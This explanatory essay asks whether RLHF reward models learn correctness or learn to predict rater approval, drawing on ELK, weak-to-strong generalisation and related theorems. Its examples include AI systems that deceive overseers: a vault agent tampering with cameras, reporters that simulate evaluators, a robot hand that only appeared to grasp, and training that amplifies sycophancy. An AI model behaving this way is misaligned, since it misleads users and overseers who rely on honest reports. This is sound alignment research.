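# Whether reward models generalise toward the truth or toward predicted human approval

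## What a reward model is trained on, and where truth and approval part

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's answers. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two answers is better. They then use its scores in place of further human judgements, because a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. The overall technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

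People who judge answers make some predictable mistakes, because they share common misconceptions and like to hear that they are right. A reward model trained on their judgements could reproduce those mistakes when it scores new answers. Since raters mostly choose correct answers, the model could instead have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, and so score correctly where the raters would make mistakes. It is seldom possible to tell from the training data which it has learned, since on most examples the correct answer is also the one a person would approve.

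### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

To collect the preferences, the developer shows a rater one prompt with two answers and asks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Early work at Anthropic used a scale with eight grades, an even number, so that raters could not choose a tie. Most projects keep only which answer won and discard how strongly the rater preferred it. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The work is expensive.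 Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract with a data vendor, which costs about $500,000 and provides weekly batches of labels over six weeks.

A preference label records a choice without the reason for it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense and may only have been clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative. Some prompts have no correct answer, as in his example of a pair of chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists experts, other AI models and automatic verifiers as sources of labels in addition to ordinary raters. Where a verifier exists, as for a mathematics problem with a known solution, a developer can pair a right answer with a wrong one so that the label records correctness, but much of what people ask a chatbot cannot be checked this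 way.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward model supplies the strengths, and training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

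$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is small when the answer the rater preferred scores clearly higher than the one the rater rejected. With equal scores it is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is two points behind, so the loss penalises confident disagreement with a rater far more than indecision. The formula contains no term for truth. It also sets no fixed scale, since adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* advises against reading a raw score as an absolute quantity, and recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream.

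Reward models come in two forms. A scalar reward model is a language model whose next-word output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built one by adding a linear layer to the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and training it for one pass over human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. A generative judge writes a critique or a stretch of reasoning and then gives a verdict. Researchers call it a generative verifier when they train it to say whether an answer is correct. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which released a public human preference dataset, trained both forms. Its scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but a generative judge built on that model failed, and only a model that already reasoned before answering worked. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the two forms. Both forms can learn from the same human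 labels, so either could generalise toward the truth or toward predicted human approval.

A trained reward model can be used to steer a language model in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to a frozen copy of its starting version. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, the developer draws ten to thirty or more answers per prompt and fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-N sampling skips the fine-tuning and gives the user the highest-scoring of N answers.

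All of these methods push a language model's output toward whatever the reward model scores highly, even where those scores are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that KL-penalised training and best-of-N make a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates, across the starting model's answers, with a weight that rises with the reward. A reward model that overrates pleasant falsehoods will therefore tend to yield a language model that produces more of them.

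### Two scorers that fit the same labels

A correctness-tracking reward model scores answers by whether they are right, even when people would misjudge them. An approval-predicting reward model scores answers by how a human rater would judge them, even when the rater would be wrong. An answer can be right or wrong, and a rater can approve of it or not, which makes four cases.

| Answer | Rater | Correctness-tracking score | Approval-predicting score |
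|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approves | High | High |
| Right | Disapproves | High | Low |
| Wrong | Approves | Low | High |
| Wrong | Disapproves | Low | Low |

Scoring answers by truth and scoring them by approval give the same result when raters approve right answers and reject wrong ones, which covers most of the data if the raters are competent. The scores differ when raters reject a right answer or approve a wrong one. A diagnostic pair is a correct answer and a wrong answer to the same prompt, where people tend to prefer the wrong one. For example, a user might ask whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. One answer is yes, with some detail about the wall's length, and the other is no, because the wall is far too narrow. The pair is diagnostic if most raters prefer the first answer.

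Shapira and colleagues use a similar construction for a user who has revealed a false belief. They sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user, and observe that only comparisons across the two groups, which they call mixed pairs, can shift the scores of one group relative to the other. If the raters' preferences have the Bradley–Terry form, and the reward model has unlimited labels and is flexible enough to fit them, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the raters' log-odds, averaged over the mixed pairs, favour agreement. Agreement can therefore win most of the comparisons and still receive the lower average reward. For example, if raters lean 60 to 40 toward agreement on nine mixed pairs and 99 to 1 toward correction on a tenth, the tenth outweighs the other nine combined and the average reward favours correction.

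With enough labelled mixed pairs in the training set, an ideal learner reproduces the raters' bias. But real training sets are finite, and on subjects where they contain few or no diagnostic pairs, whether the reward model favours truth or approval depends on how it generalises from the rest of the data.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, each between a right and a wrong answer, and raters predictably choose the wrong answer in 40 of them, say because all 40 touch on popular misconceptions. A reward model that tracks correctness matches 96% of the labels, while one that predicts approval matches 100%. The other 960 comparisons can't distinguish the two models, because both choose the right answer. Training favours the approval-predictor by more than the gap of four percentage points suggests. If each model always scores its preferred answer two points higher, the average loss is 0.13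 for the approval-predictor and 0.21 for the correctness-tracker, and the 40 mislabelled comparisons account for about two fifths of the correctness-tracker's loss.

If the developer finds and removes the 40 errors, both models match all 960 remaining labels and have equal losses. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish them, because the two models would agree on all of it. Leaving the errors in may not make the difference easy to spot either, since real labels are noisy; Lambert describes accuracy across raters as relatively low. If the raters also make random errors on 250 of the other 960 comparisons, the correctness-tracker matches 71% of the labels and the approval-predictor 75%. A developer who sees only one of these figures could attribute the whole shortfall to noise.

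Both models can then be tested on 200 new diagnostic pairs, on which raters always err. A model gets a pair right when it gives the correct answer the higher score. The correctness-tracker would score 100%, the approval-predictor 0%, and a model that guesses about 50%.

Accuracy well below 50% therefore shows that a reward model can tell the two answers apart but tends to score the wrong one higher. A model that cannot tell them apart will be right about half the time; on 200 pairs, its accuracy will fall between roughly 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. If a model is right on only 10% of the pairs, reversing its verdicts would give the right answer on 90%. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained a reward model on pattern puzzles and tested it on questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which invite a quick wrong answer. On one set of these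 questions, it gave the correct answer the higher score only 13.2% of the time, although the same underlying language model reached 100% after tuning on questions of that type.

A low figure does not show that human approval was the cause, because the tempting answer may also be longer or more like common internet text. In this case, the untuned language model already gave the correct answer the higher probability on only 36.8% of the pairs, so some of the lean toward the wrong answer existed before any reward training. A figure near 50% is also ambiguous. A model that chooses the correct answer on 100 pairs about history and the answer people would approve of on 100 pairs about health would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

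### Tests that pull truth and approval apart

The 200 test pairs in the example are a different kind of comparison from those used for training. Researchers use "source distribution" for the data a reward model learns from and "target distribution" for the different data they use to test its generalisation. Clymer and colleagues assembled 69 shifts from a source to a target distribution. They judged which of two responses was better by how well each followed the instruction, so for a plain factual question the better response is the correct one.

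Some of the 69 are simply large. For example, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B was trained on Python programming tasks and then scored answers to questions on US history, where it reached 84% accuracy. This is impressive transfer, but it doesn't show whether the model tracks correctness or predicts approval, because on ordinary history questions the right answer is again mostly the one people would approve.

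A probing shift, by contrast, is a change from source to target data that researchers design to reveal a particular wrong generalisation. The source might be everyday instructions and exam questions, and the target might be problems on which people make a well-known logical error. A reward model that had learned to imitate human judgement would then score the wrong answer above the correct one. To build such a target, researchers need errors that ordinary raters make but somebody else can reliably correct. The test is needed even when average accuracy is good because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, a language model trained against a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The reward model therefore has to hold up in the worst case too.

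There are three main views of what a reward model learns when its training data don't determine this. The first is that it learns to predict the rater, mistakes included. The literature on eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting a network to report what it represents as true) calls such a model a human simulator. The second is that it learns to recognise correct answers, because the underlying language model already represents much of what is true and the labels mostly point to that. This would make it close to what the same literature calls a direct translator. The third is that it learns neither, and scores answers by features that merely accompany correctness and approval in the training data, such as length or similarity to common internet text.

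## The view that reward models learn to predict the rater

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, makes the most careful case for this view, using a security system as its example. It examines how to train a neural network to report facts that it represents internally but that its trainers cannot observe. Researchers usually call this problem ELK.

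### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building with too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well. Given camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, the system's predictor generates the footage the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge samples of this predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage that model scores highly.

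Some actions keep thieves out, while others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. Extra cameras would make this harder, but a capable enough search might find a way to defeat them all. The predictor must still somehow account for the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera will show afterwards. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still there, they could reject such plans without understanding how they worked.

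Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output head that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. It is trained only on questions about situations that people fully understand, such as a weak AI operating the vault and tampering with the sensors only in obvious ways. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow. They find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already represents what is happening and the most natural way to answer may be to put that into words.

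To see how it could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have one variable for the contents of each point in space. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". Two very different reporters could then answer every training question correctly:

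- The direct translator reads the predictor's variables and converts them into the human's. It finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether that point lies inside the vault.
- The human simulator reads only the footage and the actions, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude.

If a thief leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The training questions include no such case, because people could not have labelled it correctly.

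### What the loss can and cannot decide

The labels come from people watching footage, so the two reporters compare as the approval-predictor and the correctness-tracker did in the example of 1,000 comparisons. If the labellers' mistakes follow a pattern, such as always overlooking a certain type of fake, the human simulator has the lower loss. If the labellers never err in training, the two have equal loss. Christiano and colleagues conclude only that it is not obvious which reporter would result from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss.

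So the direct translator has a higher loss than the human simulator when the labels contain patterned errors, and never a lower loss when labels of this sort are error-free. This does not show that training will produce the human simulator. When the losses tie, the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

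Better-informed labellers only partly solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage. Suppose a human could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't consider. A reporter that imitated the observer would get the label wrong, but a reporter that reasoned like a more thorough human, checking all hundred, would still match the operator's labels. It would also still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows. Similarly, replacing ordinary raters with experts removes errors that experts can catch, but leaves open whether the reward model has learned to recognise right answers or to predict the experts.

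### How many errors are too many

Christiano and colleagues regard labelling errors as the lesser obstacle. They argue in an appendix that a training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would still favour it if a few labels were wrong. They call this tolerance a margin of error.

To illustrate such a margin, suppose training in effect minimises the total loss plus a penalty for complexity, and the penalty is 100 points higher for a reward model that predicts approval than for one that tracks correctness. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, each predictable error added two points more to the correctness-tracker's loss than to the approval-predictor's. The 40 errors added 80 points, which is less than the 100-point difference in penalty, so training still favours the correctness-tracker. At 50 errors the two are level. If the developer collects ten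 times as many labels as in the example, with the same error rate, the 400 errors add 800 points and training strongly favours the approval-predictor. The result depends on the number of patterned errors, so a larger dataset of the same quality makes the problem worse. Random slips are less of a concern, because neither model can predict them.

The appendix proposes several ways to stay within the margin:

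- Penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that arbitrary preferences cost nothing.
- Have an AI critic point out how a labeller might be wrong, and drop the cases that then look doubtful.
- Find learning methods that need fewer labels. If 10,000 are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable.
- Search for the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour, then relabel or discard them.

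For very large datasets, Christiano and colleagues consider error rates as low as one in a billion, which they think people could achieve by being selective about what they label. Ordinary preference data has a far higher error rate. It also tends to be collected in the opposite way to what the appendix recommends, because when raters cannot choose a tie and developers keep only which answer won, a guess counts as much as a confident judgement.

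Some disagree that errors are secondary. Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, who expected that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best way to predict a labeller's button presses would always involve modelling the labeller. His emphasis seems to fit reward models better, since their labels are button presses and contain many errors.

### Why penalties on the reporter did not settle it

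If the labels are perfect, the human simulator and the direct translator fit them equally well. A developer could try to favour the direct translator by penalising some feature that only the human simulator has, most obviously complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor.

The predictor can grow while the human model stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Their imagined humans see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of moving objects. A direct translator must store the cell pattern of each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. Beyond some size,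 a penalty on complexity favours the simulator. A penalty on computation time can also favour it if human-style reasoning takes little enough computation on the training questions.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* cover 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One family of proposals started from two situations with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator must give the same answer to both because it uses only the footage and the actions, while the direct translator gives different answers. The entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

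A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the outcome of a random draw. Like the human simulator, it works out which situations a human would consider possible given the footage. It then uses the predictor's state to pick one and answers as if that one were real. If a human who saw the footage would put a 5% probability on theft, the reporter would answer "stolen" in about 5% of such cases, regardless of whether a theft had happened in those cases. Its answers depend on the predictor's state but convey none of the predictor's information about the diamond. On the training questions, humans are sure of what happened, so the reporter has only one situation to pick from and answers correctly. This variant is much simpler and faster than direct translation wherever human simulation is.

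Counterexamples like this show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they abandoned an idea once they could describe a consistent situation in which it failed, even an unlikely one. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. A penalty that fails this test might still work on the networks that developers train.

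### The impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the argument mathematically. It describes training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, decisions or rewards, and whose arrows show which of these affect which others.

One example is a model that learns to tell whether a piece of code is correct. Here $Y$ is whether the code is correct, $D$ is the model's answer, and $E$ is the verdict of an engineer who reads the code. The reward $U$ is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. When the engineer cannot observe $Y$ directly, $Y$ affects the reward only through the signs of it that the engineer notices.

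Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value of $Y$ that the model considers most probable. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider correct. The term extends "human simulator" to evaluators that are not people, such as an AI that supplies the preference labels for a reward model.

Their Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes. Let $x$ be everything the model observes. A mistake is learnable if, in some training situation, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

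$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid x) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

The theorem is that every model with the highest possible expected reward in training is then an evaluation simulator. Suppose an engineer checks a model's verdicts on programs and overlooks a certain type of subtle bug 80% of the time. For a program with such a bug, answering "correct" gets an expected reward of 0.8 and answering "incorrect" gets 0.2, so the optimal model gives the wrong answer even if it represents the bug. If the engineer overlooked such bugs only 30% of the time, the honest answer would get 0.7 and would be optimal. The model can therefore learn to reproduce a mistake only if it can recognise in advance that the engineer is more likely than not to make it.

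Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere. Agreeing with the evaluator and giving the most probable truth are therefore the same policy in training. A model that agrees with the evaluator everywhere earns full reward in training but gives wrong answers in other situations. Friedl and colleagues conclude that a training method indifferent between all models with optimal training performance may produce this model. They call a method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either.

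Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on that assumption. A method that produced the honest model 999 times in 1,000 could still count as indifferent, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how likely failure is. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, as a limit on all feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour. But the theorem would not apply to a method that depended only on behaviour if developers could show that its inductive bias favoured honesty.

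Both theorems also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. These assumptions set aside the mismatch between human and machine concepts that was the main worry in the 2021 report. Theorem 5.1 further requires that the model's answers not influence the facts on which the reward depends, and that no single policy be optimal in all circumstances. These two conditions come from earlier work by Richens and Everitt, who proved that an agent which performs optimally under enough changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Friedl and colleagues need that result to call the evaluation simulator dishonest, since without it the model might believe its wrong answers.

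### A reward model as a reporter

The SmartVault corresponds to a reward model roughly as follows.

| SmartVault | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Predictor of camera footage | Language model pretrained to predict text |
| Reporter head | Scoring head |
| Question about the diamond | Prompt with an answer to score |
| Label from a person who watches the footage | Preference of a rater who reads the answers |
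| Direct translator | Correctness-tracking model |
| Human simulator | Approval-predicting model |

The comparison is inexact because a predictor of camera footage needs to represent what is in the vault, which affects what the camera later shows, while a predictor of text often does better by representing what people believe. For example, a web page on the Great Wall of China may well repeat the false claim that the wall is visible from the Moon, and a network using that claim will predict the page better than one using the truth. So the pretrained network might not represent the truth on a given subject at all, and where it does, it probably represents the popular belief as well.

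Christiano and colleagues mostly imagine a human simulator as a reporter that builds its own model of human reasoning, but in a scalar reward model it would look different. The scoring head is usually a single linear layer, which only takes a weighted sum of features that the network has already computed. It cannot simulate anyone by itself, but it could give a large weight to a feature that tracks whether people would find an answer convincing. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues discuss reporters that reuse the predictor's knowledge of humans, and call this almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together. Developers of reward models usually do so, since they adjust the network's own weights along with the scoring head. That makes approval easy to compute, but if the network also represents the truth, correctness may be just as easy to compute, and the arguments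 about complexity would then favour neither.

The labels also differ, because a reporter is trained on questions that people can answer with confidence, whereas raters give preferences on whatever prompts they receive. Preferences reflect more than accuracy, so the argument applies only to the part of a reward model's score that concerns factual or logical correctness.

### Whether real training meets the conditions

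The requirement that mistakes be learnable is probably the easiest of Theorem 5.1's conditions to meet. People who share a misconception make the same mistake, and the subject of the prompt indicates when they will make it. Under the theorem's definition, a subject qualifies if 60% of raters choose the false answer, but not if only 30% do.

The Bradley–Terry loss, however, trains a reward model to match the proportion of raters who choose each answer, not only the majority's choice. When 30% choose the false answer, the loss is lowest if the true answer scores higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points. The true answer still scores higher, but the false one would overtake it if it gained a point for better formatting. Errors made by a minority of raters can therefore affect how a reward model ranks answers, even though they are not learnable mistakes in the theorem's sense.

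The theorem also requires optimal performance, which real reward models do not reach. A model trained on each noisy label only once, as the one in *Nemotron-Cascade* was, may never learn a rare pattern of error. Suppose the 40 errors in the earlier example involve 40 unrelated misconceptions. To predict such errors on new subjects, the model has to treat popular misconceptions as a category. This is easy if pretraining has already produced a feature for what people commonly believe, and hard otherwise.

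It is even less clear whether a reward model that reproduces a rater's error represents the truth. Richens and Everitt's result covers agents that perform optimally under many changes to their environment, and good accuracy on one fixed set of preferences is much weaker evidence. Experiments that try to read truth from a network's internal activations test this more directly. The condition that answers must not influence the facts is not a problem, because raters usually judge the answers before the reward model is trained.

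Theorem 5.2 assumes error-free labels, which ordinary preference data does not have, though mathematics problems with verified solutions come closer. Indifference, as Friedl and colleagues define it, fairly describes what developers currently know. The starting network, the optimiser and the order of the data all make some solutions easier to reach than others, but nobody has shown that these influences reliably favour correctness. The theorems therefore support the claim that approval-predicting is a possible result of error-free training, and a likely one where errors are common, predictable and numerous enough for the model to learn. How often this happens is an empirical question. Friedl and colleagues ran no experiments on reward models and hope that others will study how honest behaviour generalises.

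### Reporters that reason for themselves

One objection is that the human simulator is only one of a larger class of reporters that answer questions without consulting the predictor's understanding of the situation. Since a reporter has to answer questions that humans can answer, it could reason its way to the answers itself, in a way that may or may not resemble human reasoning. Its training doesn't require the extra step of predicting what a human would say. If the labels are correct, "work out the answer" describes the task at least as simply as "predict the labeller".

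Such a reporter would also fail on hard questions, but the cause would be a lack of ability. The predictor might represent where the diamond is, while the reporter had learned only reasoning good enough for the easy cases. On this account, the remedy is a reporter with a different structure that reads the predictor, and looking for a desire to please would be a mistake.

The objection weakens the argument from error-free labels, where the human simulator is just one of many reporters with the same loss as the direct translator. It has much less force when the labels contain patterned errors, because a reporter that reasons well by its own methods will give answers that differ from those labels, and so will have a higher loss than one that reproduces the errors for whatever reason.

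A reward model that predicts approval should fail where raters fail, while one that reasons poorly should fail on hard problems generally, including those on which people have no typical wrong answer. These predictions overlap on problems that people get wrong by reasoning too quickly. The reward model that Clymer and colleagues tested on the Cognitive Reflection Test might therefore have been predicting human judgement, or it might have taken the same shortcut that misleads people.

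### Modelling what the rater believes

Even if a reward model learns to predict its raters, a developer might still be able to use those predictions. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback in light of what the rater believed had happened. In their example, from early experiments with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it appeared to be holding it. Taken at face value, this feedback rewards putting the hand in front of the ball, but a developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat it as evidence that they value grasping.

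Lang and Forré describe each episode by a list of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let $\lambda_i$ be how strongly feature $i$ is actually present, $\epsilon_i$ how strongly the rater believes it is present, and $R_i$ how much the rater values it. The episode's true value $G$ and the rater's feedback $F$ are then

$$G = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad F = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

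Suppose a rater gives 10 points to a video in which a hand is only in front of a ball but seems to hold it. The rater believes the hand grasped the ball, so grasping must be worth 10. The episode's true value is the score the rater would give if they knew the hand was only in front of the ball, which cannot be inferred from this video alone. If the rater then gives 0 points to a second video, shot from the side so that the gap is visible, the first episode is also worth 0.

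Lang and Forré prove more generally that the developer can recover the true values unambiguously when the rater's beliefs across all observations linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur. In the example, the second video supplies the missing belief.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The main theory assumes that the rater gives a numerical score, though an appendix covers choices between options. The developer must also know the features, the rater's beliefs about them and how strongly each feature is actually present. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a richer model can replace the true one if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows. As a preliminary proposal for future experiments, they suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained network.

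In the Great Wall example, the method would treat a rater's vote for the false answer as a misinformed person's attempt to pick the correct one. Accurately predicting the rater's beliefs would help with this, though using that prediction as the score would be harmful. But to score the next answer, the developer still needs to know whether it is correct. If nobody can check, this information has to come from the network, and extracting it is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

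## The view that reward models learn to recognise correct answers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, bases its case for optimism on the idea that a language model that can write a complicated program should also represent whether the program does what the user asked. If pretraining has taught the model what a correct answer is, the labels only need to indicate that the score should measure correctness, and they can do that even if some of them are wrong. Even Christiano and colleagues found a similar outcome plausible at first sight for their reporter.

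Learning the raters' errors, by contrast, makes a network more complex. It needs only one feature to score answers by correctness, but to reproduce its raters' choices it also needs a list of exceptions. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, each predictable error added two points to the correctness-tracker's loss. Suppose the 40 errors come from 40 unrelated misconceptions, and each exception adds three points to a penalty on complexity. Learning any one of them then raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, and this would still be true with ten times as many labels if every new error involved a new misconception. But if the same 40 misconceptions came up ten times each, every exception would lower the loss by 20 points. A single feature for popular belief, if pretraining has produced one, could also account for all 40 errors at once.

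Some evidence suggests that human errors are hard to imitate. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) found that current language models are much worse at simulating human-like mistakes in elementary mathematics than at solving the problems correctly. A reward model's task is easier, though, because it only has to score a wrong answer that already exists. It can favour a false claim that is common in web text without simulating any faulty reasoning.

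### Weak supervisors and strong students

To test whether a model can do better than its labels, Burns and colleagues replaced the human rater with a small language model. They fine-tuned this supervisor on true labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's flawed labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels to find the ceiling, meaning the accuracy it could reach with perfect supervision. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

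$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Results differed greatly between the three kinds of task.

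| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, such as science questions and ethical judgements | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | An added "confidence loss" raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some small gaps in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size helped, especially for large students |
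| Human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student to predict the text of the answers first added roughly 10–20 points |

The confidence loss allows the student to overrule its supervisor. It replaces each label with a mixture of the label and the student's current verdict, rounded to 0 or 1:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{supervisor's label} + \alpha\cdot\text{student's verdict}$$

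For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor labels an answer incorrect (0) and the student leans toward correct (1), the target is 0.75, so training strengthens the student's judgement. This helps when the student is right, but it would equally entrench a misconception the student picked up in pretraining.

Several other results suggest that fine-tuning mostly draws out what the network already represents. On seven of the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five labelled examples in the prompt, and for the largest models the two were often about equally accurate. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. With true labels, probes on the pretrained network averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning. After the network was fine-tuned on the supervisor's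 flawed labels, probes trained on true labels reached 78%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, and the probes were noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers.

The students may have already seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this concern with image classifiers. They used labels from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with 56.6% accuracy, to train a student that had been pretrained on images without category labels. The student reached 64.2%, recovering about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the 74.9% ceiling (the PGR).

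### When the student copies its supervisor

With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly reproduces every predictable error and has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Burns and colleagues' students must have copied some of their supervisor's errors, because they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. On the preference data, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point would have added about 5 points of PGR on the preference data and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that point requires true labels.

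Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. This is the best evidence in the paper that truth is easier to learn than error. But Burns and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to human supervisors, because a network pretrained on human text has learned a lot about human mistakes but little about those of small language models.

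They therefore constructed errors that the student could easily predict. In one experiment, a simple classifier answered science questions using only some of the features from a language model's activations, and its answers were used to train a student classifier that could use all the features. The student could reproduce its supervisor exactly, and was not substantially more accurate. When they instead flipped true labels at random, at the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

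Another experiment held the error rate fixed and varied only which examples had wrong labels. When the wrong labels fell on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a small model's errors. When the errors were random, accuracy often improved throughout training.

The most extreme test added a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to every prompt. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Training with the confidence loss, which had reached a PGR of around 0.8 on the original tasks, averaged 0.046. When the prompt contains the supervisor's verdict, training does almost nothing to make a network use its own knowledge.

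The argument that errors are harder to imitate than truth therefore holds for irregular errors but not for errors the network can easily predict. Human misconceptions probably lie between these cases. No prompt contains the rater's verdict, but pretraining may well have produced a feature that represents popular belief. Such a feature would also be less useful than the added sentence, because it predicts ratings better than correctness does only in the minority of comparisons where raters err.

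Whether the student can correct an error also depends on having knowledge that its supervisor lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. It attributes the gain to the two models' complementary knowledge, and examines this with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. A reward model has much less complementary knowledge where its pretraining text repeats the rater's misconception.

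Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves, for a simplified type of student, that only part of a supervisor's error passes to the student, so the most accurate supervisor need not produce the best student. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), recent theory finds that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows correction. Roughly, a wrong label does little harm if the network represents that example as similar to many others with right labels. A slip on an ordinary history question is more likely to meet this condition than a misconception that affects every question on a subject.

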